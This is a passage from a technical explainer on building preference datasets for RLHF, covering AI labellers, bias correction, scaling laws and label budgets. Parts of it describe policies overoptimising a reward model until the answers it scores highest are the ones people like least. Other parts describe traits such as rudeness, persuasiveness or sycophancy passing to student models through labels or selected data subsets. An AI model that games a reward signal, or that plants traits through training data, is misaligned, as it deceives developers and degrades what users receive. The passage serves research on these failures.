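Newer labellers may also need less guidance. All the project's language models, voting together as a judge, averaged 86.0% on the same seven benchmarks, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the filtered data. They did better than the best reward model on tests of correctness but worse on human preferences from LMArena (75.7% against 79.8%). The researchers could not afford to run fully automatic labelling with the strongest models of the time, and those models are now old.

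A much cheaper method trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on a small set of human labels and uses it to label the rest. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared this method with training policies on 100 times as many original labels from HH-RLHF. In a small human evaluation, the probe's labels produced a better policy with IPO and a worse one with DPO. This fits the earlier finding that IPO limits how far a single wrong label can move the policy.

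### Sending the hard comparisons to people

Routing means choosing which comparisons people label and leaving the others to a model. *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), by Miranda and colleagues, is an early example. Several later methods differ mainly in how they make that choice.

Xu and colleagues use a reward model to find likely labeling errors. They train it on GPT-4o's labels and rank all the comparisons by how strongly its scores support the recorded label. They keep strongly supported labels and automatically reverse strongly contradicted ones. People label comparisons by hand, starting with the next most contradicted. The researchers leave out part of the uncertain middle of the ranking, train a new reward model and repeat.

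Human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and labels for 7% of the Reddit summaries raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labeling the same number of HH-RLHF comparisons at random raised accuracy by only about one point.

Choosing the right comparisons wasn't enough. In a separate five-round test, accuracy stayed near 75% both without human labels and when the researchers used each human label once and kept all the doubtful AI labels. There were too few human labels to outweigh the errors in the AI labels. Including each human label four times in the training data and leaving out doubtful comparisons raised accuracy to 87.7%. Eight copies worked less well than four, and the researchers warn that too many copies make the model overfit to the selected labels. They suggest starting with more copies and using fewer as human labels accumulate.

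Accuracies near 90% are surprisingly high for this dataset, given how often people and other language models disagree with its labels. The test labels in this experiment may have been unusually consistent. If so, routing would achieve less on ordinary data.

A policy trained with DPO on the routed HH-RLHF labels also improved, beating the starting model 58.1% of the time, more often than one trained entirely on human labels did. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the removal of noisy comparisons. However, their method can miss GPT-4o's consistent biases. If GPT-4o nearly always prefers lists, the reward model learns to prefer them too, and those labels end up among the trusted ones. The only safeguard is that humans check a sample of the trusted labels, less than 0.1% of the data.

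AI labellers are also less accurate for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a model that predicts each person's choices from a profile, and ask whose real choices are most worth collecting. They estimate the model's error on each comparison as

error = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

Here p is the labeller's probability that the person prefers the first answer, and μ is the average prediction of three other models. If both are 0.9, the estimated error is 0.09. If p is 0.9 but μ is 0.3, the estimated error rises to 0.57. That comparison should go to the person.

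The paper's method, WAPA, can then give extra weight to people whose labels are poor overall. At the strongest setting in the main experiments, someone whose labels are 0.6 accurate gets about 2.7 times the weight of someone at 0.8. With true labels for 20% of comparisons, policies recovered 75–86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. The policy experiments used synthetic profiles with synthetic preferences, so they test the allocation method more than they test human feedback. If all the models hold the same mistaken stereotype about a group, they will agree, and the estimate will be low where a real answer would help.

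### Correcting the AI labels statistically

Another option is to measure the AI labeller's bias and subtract it. Suppose a language model judges 10,000 pairs that each contain a formatted and a plain answer, and picks the formatted one 71% of the time. People also judge 500 of these pairs, chosen at random. On those 500, the model picks the formatted answer 70% of the time and people pick it 58% of the time. The model overstates the preference by 12 points, so the corrected figure for the full set is

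71% − (70% − 58%) = 59%

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to DPO:

loss = average(loss with AI label) − average(w × [loss with AI label − loss with human label])

The first average covers the AI-labelled comparisons, and the second covers those with both human and AI labels. The weight w matters when the human labels were given to answers from a different model, such as an older one. To get w, divide the probability that the current model would write both answers by the probability that the other model would. If one answer is now twice as likely and the other three times as likely, w is 6.

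Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, use this kind of loss for image generators, without the weights, and show what it does to each comparison. Those with only an AI label keep it. A comparison that people have labelled gets a new target:

target = AI label + (all comparisons ÷ human-labelled comparisons) × (human label − AI label)

In the example, the ratio is 20. If the model chose the formatted answer (1) and the person chose the plain one (0), the target is 1 − 20, or −19. This one correction represents similar errors in the comparisons that nobody checked, but a careless human click is also multiplied by 20. Because the target is below zero, the loss on that comparison has no lower limit, as in robust DPO.

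The correction is worthwhile only if the model usually agrees with people on individual pairs. The 500 human labels alone give an estimate of 58%, plus or minus about 4.3 points. If the model disagrees with people on 15% of pairs, the correction narrows the margin to about 3.3 points. At 25% disagreement, roughly GPT-4o's rate on HH-RLHF, the margin is back to 4.3 points, so the AI labels add almost nothing. Xia and colleagues prove that a related method based on IPO does better than human labels alone, but the proof assumes that the AI's predicted probabilities get ever closer to people's real ones.

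Their experiments leave the question open. In the main tests, they simulated AI bias by randomly flipping 40% of the labels, then restored the true label for a fifth of the comparisons. On HH-RLHF, a policy trained on this mixture with ordinary DPO beat the dataset's preferred answers 55.3% of the time. The corrected loss raised this to 67.1%, close to the 68.0% achieved with entirely true labels. However, random flips are a poor imitation of a consistent preference for formatting. The researchers also didn't train a policy on only the fifth of the data with restored labels, which is the obvious alternative. A second test used a small Qwen model as the AI labeller and a larger one in place of people. The two agreed on only 62% of pairs, and the corrected loss raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%.

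The method also needs human labels that represent the target population. The weights adjust for which answers people saw, but not for who the people were. If the 500 labels come from crowdworkers in one country, the correction moves the model towards those crowdworkers' preferences. Labels from a router that sends people the hardest comparisons would also skew the correction, because the AI makes more mistakes on those. The developer would have to reserve a random sample, or record each comparison's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly.

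Even a perfect correction of the AI's labels only recovers what people chose. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that formats 20% of its answers, the ideal policy would format more than 99.9% of them under the AI's 71% preference for formatting, and about 90% under the corrected 59%.

### Biases of AI labellers

Xia and colleagues cite evidence that language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers, answers from models like themselves and whichever answer comes first. Human annotators have biases too, but an AI labeller applies its biases to every comparison in the dataset.

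A preference for the first answer is the easiest bias to deal with. Suppose the labelling model picks the first answer regardless of quality in 20% of cases. If the developer randomises the order, as the Skywork team did, half of those picks will be right by luck, and the bias turns into random errors in 10% of labels. If one model's answers always come first, the bias becomes a preference for that model. *DIAL* (2026) corrects for position using a small set of human comparisons. One series of tests used 300 comparisons for LMArena votes and 60 to 80 for two smaller datasets.

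Randomising the order of the answers doesn't remove a bias towards length or style, because neither depends on position. A developer first has to measure the bias, which takes a fair number of human labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) measures how often AI judges agree with LMArena voters. Its method needs about 870 human labels to narrow the agreement rate to a range 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. An overall agreement rate can also hide a strong bias in one kind of comparison.

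An AI labeller's bias toward its own style can distort evaluation as well as training. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges favoured "student" models trained on data written by models related to the judge. The bias was stronger for smaller students and certain types of question, and it was hard to detect, especially when the question was subjective. If a developer uses one model to write training data and a related model to measure the result, part of the measured improvement may come from this bias. Human evaluation avoids the problem, and so does a judge from an unrelated family, as long as its makers didn't train it on output from the model that wrote the training data.

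### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An AI labeller can also pass a trait to a model through comparisons unrelated to that trait, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. They first observed it when models trained on lists of numbers generated by another model picked up that model's preference for a particular animal.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, asked whether labels alone could do this. They used two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The student had no special instructions and wrote five continuations of a list of numbers. The judge had a prompt telling it to love cats, for example. For each continuation, the researchers calculated

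score = log P(numbers | judge that loves cats) − log P(numbers | neutral judge)

The researchers marked the highest-scoring continuation as preferred and the lowest as rejected, then trained the student on these pairs. They then asked it to choose its favourite animal from a list. Training raised the student's preference for the judge's favoured animal compared with a control, and training on reversed labels lowered it. The student had written all the numbers itself, so the preference must have come through the labels. In some cases, a second round of labelling and training strengthened the effect.

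The setup made transfer easier than usual. Subtracting the neutral judge's score removes everything the two judges share, such as a bias toward tidy lists, and leaves little besides the preference for the animal. The effect was also weaker for pandas than for cats and lions.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) dropped the subtraction and trained two small students by reinforcement learning on a judge's full score. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, animals and type of text, they excluded two before training and established transfer in 17 of the other 46. The transfer disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourite animals.

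These effects were small. A typical shift changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and in several successful cases the animals the student named hardly changed. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. More worryingly, judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers could pass those tendencies on to the student's answers in the same way.

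Using an unrelated judge may not be enough, because the choice of comparisons can also pass a trait to the student model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues to pick subsets of Tulu 2.5, an ordinary public preference dataset. DPO on these subsets made several student models more sycophantic or more misaligned than DPO on random subsets did. The researchers chose the subsets to produce these traits, so the result doesn't show that ordinary filtering has the same effect. But an automatic filter that discards 14 million of 40 million comparisons also selects data, and reading individual examples might not reveal a pattern in what it keeps.

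### Do AI labels repeat people's quirks more consistently?

In theory, AI labels can exaggerate the quirks of the human labels they are based on. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and an AI labeller learns this rate exactly. If the developer asks it for the more likely winner, it will choose the longer answer every time. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers has a similar effect. A model that picks the longer answer in 60% of its attempts will pick it in 73% of majority votes over nine independent attempts. Both methods also remove random human errors, which is why AI labels can look cleaner than the human labels behind them.

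If the labeller's probability is well calibrated, using it as a soft label would keep the preference at 60%. Ding and colleagues train on AI probabilities this way, while the Skywork pipeline turns its models' answers into a single verdict.

*From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of AI-assisted labelling, describes evidence that examples in a prompt can constrain a language model too much, so that it favours labels close to those shown. In the Skywork tests, human guidance and retrieved examples raised agreement with the gold labels on subjective questions from 63% to 84%, compared with 76% for people working without AI tools. Some of that gain is presumably better judgment, but some may be imitation of the particular people who made the gold labels. Fewer than 20 annotators did the labelling, including some of the paper's authors. They put objective, uncontroversial comparisons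 first, followed written guidelines and discarded pairs they couldn't decide, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* acknowledges that the data may therefore miss minority preferences.

However, the guided labels seem to have reduced one quirk, the preference for longer and better-formatted answers. On RM-Bench Hard, where the worse answer is the longer and better-formatted one, the new 8-billion-parameter reward model was right 86.5% of the time, up from 49.3% for its predecessor of the same size. The annotators and the language models were given the same kind of guidance about what mattered in each comparison. Using AI to extend a few people's judgments to many more comparisons can therefore help when those people have been careful about a known bias.

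None of these studies added a known bias to the human examples and measured how often the AI labels repeated it. Researchers could adapt Ferrara's experiment with signatures to do this. They could make one group of names win 60% of the human comparisons, have a language model label new pairs using those examples, and compare single verdicts, majority votes and soft labels. If those names won more than 60% of the new comparisons, the AI would have strengthened the bias before any reward model was trained on the data.

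## How much preference data is enough?

The amount of preference data a developer needs depends on what the model has to judge, how noisy the labels are, how capable the starting model is and how hard training will push the policy towards a high score. In one simulated experiment, reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, while Meta's reward models were still improving after more than a million. Each further improvement takes more labels than the last, so the choice of comparisons can matter more than the number collected.

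### Early learning curves

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons takes three doublings, so 56,000 extra comparisons raised accuracy by little more than 3%. Trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model approached the accuracy of a single human annotator.

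Meta collected far more data, and accuracy was still rising as new batches arrived each week. *Llama 2* (2023) describes reward models that drew on 1.4 million of the company's own comparisons and 1.5 million from public datasets. Yet the helpfulness model predicted only 63% of the choices in Meta's own helpfulness test. InstructGPT's reward models scored higher on their own test, but the two tests contain different pairs, so the scores don't show which models are better. Meta's model was right 81% of the time when annotators had called one answer "significantly better", and 55% of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. A developer who cares mainly about clear differences may have enough data long before overall accuracy levels off.

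Shen and colleagues, who ran the flipped-label experiments described earlier, also varied the size of four public datasets. SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, had the largest average gain each time its size doubled, between 2.4% and 4.7% depending on the model. On RewardBench, which tests reward models on questions unlike those in the training data, adding comparisons often didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse. In one case, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. That result probably concerns safety questions, because SafeRLHF led on those at every size while HH-RLHF led on reasoning. Whether a dataset is large enough therefore depends on what it is used for.

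*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports the same result with more data. A reward model trained on the paper's own curated mixture outperformed models trained on each of the popular public datasets and one trained on all of them combined.

Shen's 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling of the preference data than the smaller ones. A stronger starting model already recognises many good answers, so it has less to learn from the labels. Noisy labels also limit the accuracy any model can reach, and a strong model gets close to that limit sooner.

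### How far the data lets a policy go

A developer can't tell from a reward model's held-out accuracy how much they can train a policy against it before the policy's answers get worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model, using a range of KL penalties, and asked annotators to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but heavy training made them worse, and eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to the summaries that people liked least.

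Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve in more detail, using the set-up described earlier in which a large reward model stands in for people. The large model labelled 100,000 comparisons without errors, and its score counted as true quality. The researchers wrote d for the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. When a small reward model picked the best of n answers, the result followed

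true score = d(α − βd)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

true score = d(α − β log d)

Here α is how quickly quality rises at first, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the first formula. The true score then peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak rises to 1.25, but reaching it requires picking the best of about 1,400. A better reward model therefore helps most when a developer intends to optimize the policy heavily.

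More data raised the peak and reduced overoptimisation, although α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues trained for four epochs instead of one to test whether small datasets simply gave the models too few training steps. The extra epochs didn't change the true score, whereas four times as much data raised it substantially.

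The 2,000 threshold comes from error-free labels and GPT-3-generation models. Human labels are noisier, which raises the threshold, and today's starting models are far more capable, which should lower it.

DPO follows a similar curve even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality and found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but didn't prevent quality from declining.

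### The square-root law

Gao's curves left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law for this. With M comparisons and an upper limit K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain in true score grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

The derivation treats training as picking one item from a large collection. Every possible answer has a hidden true score, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The starting model picks independently of the scores, so on average it gains nothing.

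The limit K restricts how selective the policy can be. Picking the best of N answers takes a KL divergence of roughly log N, so the policy can choose among roughly e^K answers. The highest of N draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, which is σ√(2K) for e^K answers. Aouad and colleagues prove that no other policy within the limit does better.

The data sets a separate limit. M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers. The policy has no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The most it can do is find the best of the 2M answers that someone has compared. If all of them suit the prompt, the two limits together give

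gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2M)))

For large datasets, a simple design achieves about 71% of this ceiling. The developer takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair once, which uses about M comparisons and ranks the answers completely. The policy can then pick the best of √(2M) answers instead of the best of 2M. The loss is limited because taking a square root only halves a logarithm. If the labels contain random errors, the developer can rank answers by the share of comparisons they win, and with enough comparisons the errors average out.

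The law implies that returns diminish steeply. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would cost $990,000 at a dollar per label and raise log M by half, from 9.2 to 13.8. The ceiling grows with the square root of log M, so it would rise by about 22%, other things equal.

| Comparisons | Ceiling, relative to 10,000 comparisons | log M |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 9.2 |
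| 100,000 | 1.12 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.22 | 13.8 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.32 | 16.1 |

The right-hand column also gives the KL budget K that the theory recommends. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

### How well the law holds up

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts, each reward model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the researchers recorded the highest true score it reached.

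For the smallest reward models, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one based on log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to favor either. A curve based on √M explained 80%, and a straight line 57%. For the larger reward models, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the error-free ones, the curve had the same shape but fitted slightly less well. The evidence is therefore strong for some kind of logarithmic growth, but weaker for the square root in particular.

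The 22% figure comes from the theory, not from these fits. Each fitted curve has the form a + b√(log M), so the percentage gain also depends on the constant a. The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of buying more comparisons for the same prompts.

The advice about K is hard to apply because a developer can't calculate a KL budget from the size of a dataset alone. Picking the best of 8,192 answers takes a KL divergence of about 8. If every comparison counted fully, that limit would have stopped progress at about 3,000 comparisons, but the peaks kept rising up to 300,000. The theory accounts for this with a parameter p, the share of compared answers that are relevant to a given prompt, but nobody knows its value in advance. Reinforcement learning also uses up KL divergence much faster than picking the best of n, as Gao and colleagues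 found, because many of its changes to the policy are unrelated to the score.

The derivation also assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about any other answer, although reward models are meant to generalise. It requires pairs chosen in advance, without using earlier labels, and assumes the labels are correct apart from random noise. If annotators share a quirk, a policy can satisfy that quirk better with more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues leave human labels and actual policy training to future work.

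### Fewer labels, collected as the policy changes

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind collected preference labels during training instead of choosing all the pairs in advance. In their experiments, fewer than 20,000 of these labels produced as good a policy as 200,000 labels collected beforehand.

They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. In the offline version, this model writes all the answers before any training begins. The new method works through the prompts in batches of 64:

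1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. The algorithm picks two of the 16 and gets a label for them.
3. It adjusts the reward model slightly, using the new labels.
4. It adjusts the policy slightly, using the new reward model, and moves on to the next batch.

Earlier attempts at this kind of training tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The team prevented this with what they call an affirmative nudge, a small positive number added to the strength of each update. Suppose the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of beating another. The ordinary update makes the first answer more likely, with a strength of 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2, and the second less likely, with a strength of −0.2. A nudge of 0.05 would change these to +0.25 and −0.15, so on balance training would reinforce what the policy writes.

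To pick the pair in step 2, the researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model. Each starts from different random values, so their predictions differ most where labels are scarce. The algorithm picks the pair on which their predicted probabilities vary most. If all the networks predict 50%, the pair is a toss-up according to every one of them, and another label would add little information. If half predict 90% and half 10%, a label shows which half is wrong. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the algorithm passed over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and chose "positive" and "Neutral."

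In this experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback chose between responses in place of people, and it also judged the finished policies. Any flaw that model wrongly rewarded therefore counted as quality, and a method that explores more efficiently may also find such flaws sooner. The schedule would also be hard to reproduce with people. Reaching 20,000 labels in batches of 64 means updating both models more than 300 times, while data vendors often deliver once a week. The team also tested a version that retrains from scratch after every 25,600 labels, which is closer to how developers work, but it performed worse.

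Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected their way would match a billion collected offline. They had 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison for each, so the projection extrapolates to five times their data for the new method and 5,000 times for the old one. It also assumes that both win rates keep approaching 100% along the same kind of curve.

Large multiples like these arise partly because learning curves are flat. If offline training followed the square-root law, going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels would raise the ceiling by only 11%, so any method that made the policy 11% better at 20,000 labels would count as a tenfold saving. Similarly, a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels would take an improvement of about 22%. The saving is real if labels are what the developer has to pay for, but the improvement in the policy is much more modest than the multiple.

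### Choosing which comparisons to label

Active selection means using what the model has already learned to decide which comparisons people should judge next. Because labels are harder to obtain than answers, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this choice as an experiment design problem, where the goal is to decide how often each possible pair should appear among n labels for DPO.

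Many methods choose the pairs whose score gap is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels. Suppose the estimated gap for one pair is 3, give or take 2, and for another it is 0.3, give or take 1. The first estimate is less precise, but the first answer almost certainly wins. In the second pair, either answer could be better. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

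margin of error − size of the estimated gap

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.7 for the second. They also prove how much this can save in an extreme case. Take 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a true gap of 1 and one with a gap of only 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, choosing by uncertainty alone needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels to find every winner, because it tries to measure all the gaps equally well. Their rule needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. On real preference data it also beat earlier methods.

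The rule is designed to predict every winner correctly, which isn't quite what a developer wants. Near-ties take the most labels to settle but matter least, since a policy loses little by choosing the slightly worse answer. *Llama 2* instead argues that accuracy matters most on clearly different answers. And if people are evenly split on a pair, no number of labels will produce a winner, and the rule will keep requiring more. Asghari's method is less likely to get stuck, because it stops choosing such pairs once its 100 networks all predict a toss-up.

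Tournaments offer another way to choose which items to compare. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with hidden values and paired them as a chess tournament would, matching items whose current ratings made the outcome hard to predict. This took fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better. But 100 items have only 4,950 possible pairs, so each item could be compared with many others. A typical preference dataset has only two answers per prompt and compares them once, so it can't use a tournament.

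The amount of data needed also depends on how a developer builds the pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) generated N answers to each prompt and paired the best with a random one. 2,048 comparisons with N at 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N at 2, but required twice as many generated answers. However, a reward model determined which answer was best. A person would have to read all 16, so fewer comparisons wouldn't necessarily mean less work.

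Some evidence also suggests that selection helps less than its inventors hope. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a two-stage rule in DPO, with the policy writing new answers as it trained. The rule first picked prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then filtered the pairs by score gap. It had little or no advantage over random choice at the same budget. One likely reason is that a strong current model already writes varied and relevant answers, so a random pair of them is informative enough. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on pairs of dissimilar answers often helped their smallest reward model but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more.

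Training on a selected subset of existing comparisons sometimes gives better results than training on all of them. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) ranked labelled comparisons by how difficult they were for a model trained with DPO. Policies trained on the selected subsets beat those trained on the full dataset in 88% of cases, with GPT-4o as the judge. This selection saves training time and may remove unhelpful examples, but it doesn't reduce labelling costs because the comparisons must be labelled first.

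### How quickly do comparisons go out of date?

*Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the policy writes answers unlike those in the original comparisons, so Meta collected new comparisons with the latest model before each round of training.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why more of the old data may not help. When a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, training makes it most accurate on the answers in its training data. Suppose people like longer answers up to 300 words and then lose patience, but the reward model can only fit a straight line between length and reward. If all the recorded answers have between 50 and 200 words, the best line slopes upwards, and a policy trained on it will soon write 500 words. The line would still slope upwards after a million more comparisons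 between short answers, but a few hundred between long ones would correct it.

Old comparisons still have value, though. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in place of people, and the researchers trained a new small reward model. They compared three ways of using the accumulated data:

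- only the latest round's comparisons
- a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round
- everything collected so far

Using all the data worked best, but by the fourth round that meant training on four times as much data, so the advantage may come from size alone. The fixed-size sample is a fairer test of whether age matters. It did slightly better than the latest data, so a mixture of old and new comparisons was at least as useful as the same number of new ones.

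That result may depend on how the researchers started each round. Here they always restarted from the original supervised model, so the policy had to pass through the kinds of answers that the early comparisons covered. When they continued from the previous policy instead, a policy that had overoptimised usually failed to recover. Improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained with every method they tried. The models were very small by current standards, and simulated labels can't show whether people's tastes change between rounds.

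Data from other models can also help. *Llama 2* reports that public comparisons did not harm Meta's reward models, so the company kept them even after collecting its own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) found that comparisons between answers from Llama 3 could improve a policy based on Zephyr, a quite different model. It attributes such gains to the quality and diversity of the answers, which can outweigh the mismatch between the models. A developer with old comparisons should usually keep them and spend any new money on comparing answers from the current policy.

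### Setting a budget

The published curves come from other people's models, prompts and annotators, so a developer has to measure their own curve. The following steps require only a first batch of labels.

**The test set should come first.** It should contain answers from the current policy, judged by people who supplied none of the training labels, and it has to be large. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons per batch, enough to measure an accuracy of 65% to within about 3 points. That is too coarse to detect the gain of about one point that Stiennon and colleagues got from doubling their data. Testing both reward models on the same pairs reduces the number of comparisons needed. If exactly one model is right on 10% of the pairs, about 3,800 comparisons are enough to measure the difference in accuracy to within one point.

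**Training on subsets that double in size shows how much more data helps.** With 20,000 comparisons, these might be 1,250, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and the full set, each containing the one before. Each size needs several runs with different random seeds because the differences are small. If accuracy rises from 60% to 62%, 63.5%, 64.5% and 65%, the last doubling added half a point. The next would need another 20,000 labels and probably add less. Shen and colleagues recommend a shorter version of this test for anyone who releases a dataset, which is to report how much better a model does when trained on the whole set than on 10–25% of it.

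It helps to draw the subsets in two ways. Random subsets contain nearly all the annotators, so they show what more labels from the same people would add. Subsets that include all the labels from some annotators and none from the others show what more people would add. If accuracy keeps rising for annotators in the training data but not for new ones, the extra labels are mostly teaching the model individual tastes, and the money should go to recruiting more annotators.

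**The policy needs testing as well as the reward model.** One test is to take reward models trained on two or three of the dataset sizes on the curve, have each pick the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256 answers, and ask people to judge the picks. If quality peaks at a larger number of answers with the full dataset than with the small one, more data is still allowing the policy to be optimized further before quality falls. If the peak hardly moves, the problem may be a quirk common to all the labels.

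**New labels should be compared with the alternatives.** A second epoch needs no new labels, so it should come first, although Gao's result suggests it won't help much. The next option is cleaning the existing labels. Under the rule for random errors given earlier, cutting the share of wrong labels from 20% to 10% makes 20,000 comparisons worth about 35,600, the same as buying 15,600 new ones. Doing this by relabelling everything would take a second opinion on all 20,000 and a third on the 6,400 or so where the first two disagree. That adds up to about 26,400 labels, so buying new comparisons is cheaper. Relabelling is cheaper only if the developer can find most of the errors by checking fewer than 15,600 labels, for instance by starting with those that disagree most strongly with a reward model's predictions.

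Before committing to a large order, the developer can collect 1,000 labels for each option, including human checks of AI labels, and train a reward model on each set. If the differences between the models are too small to see on the test set, the cheapest option is a reasonable choice.
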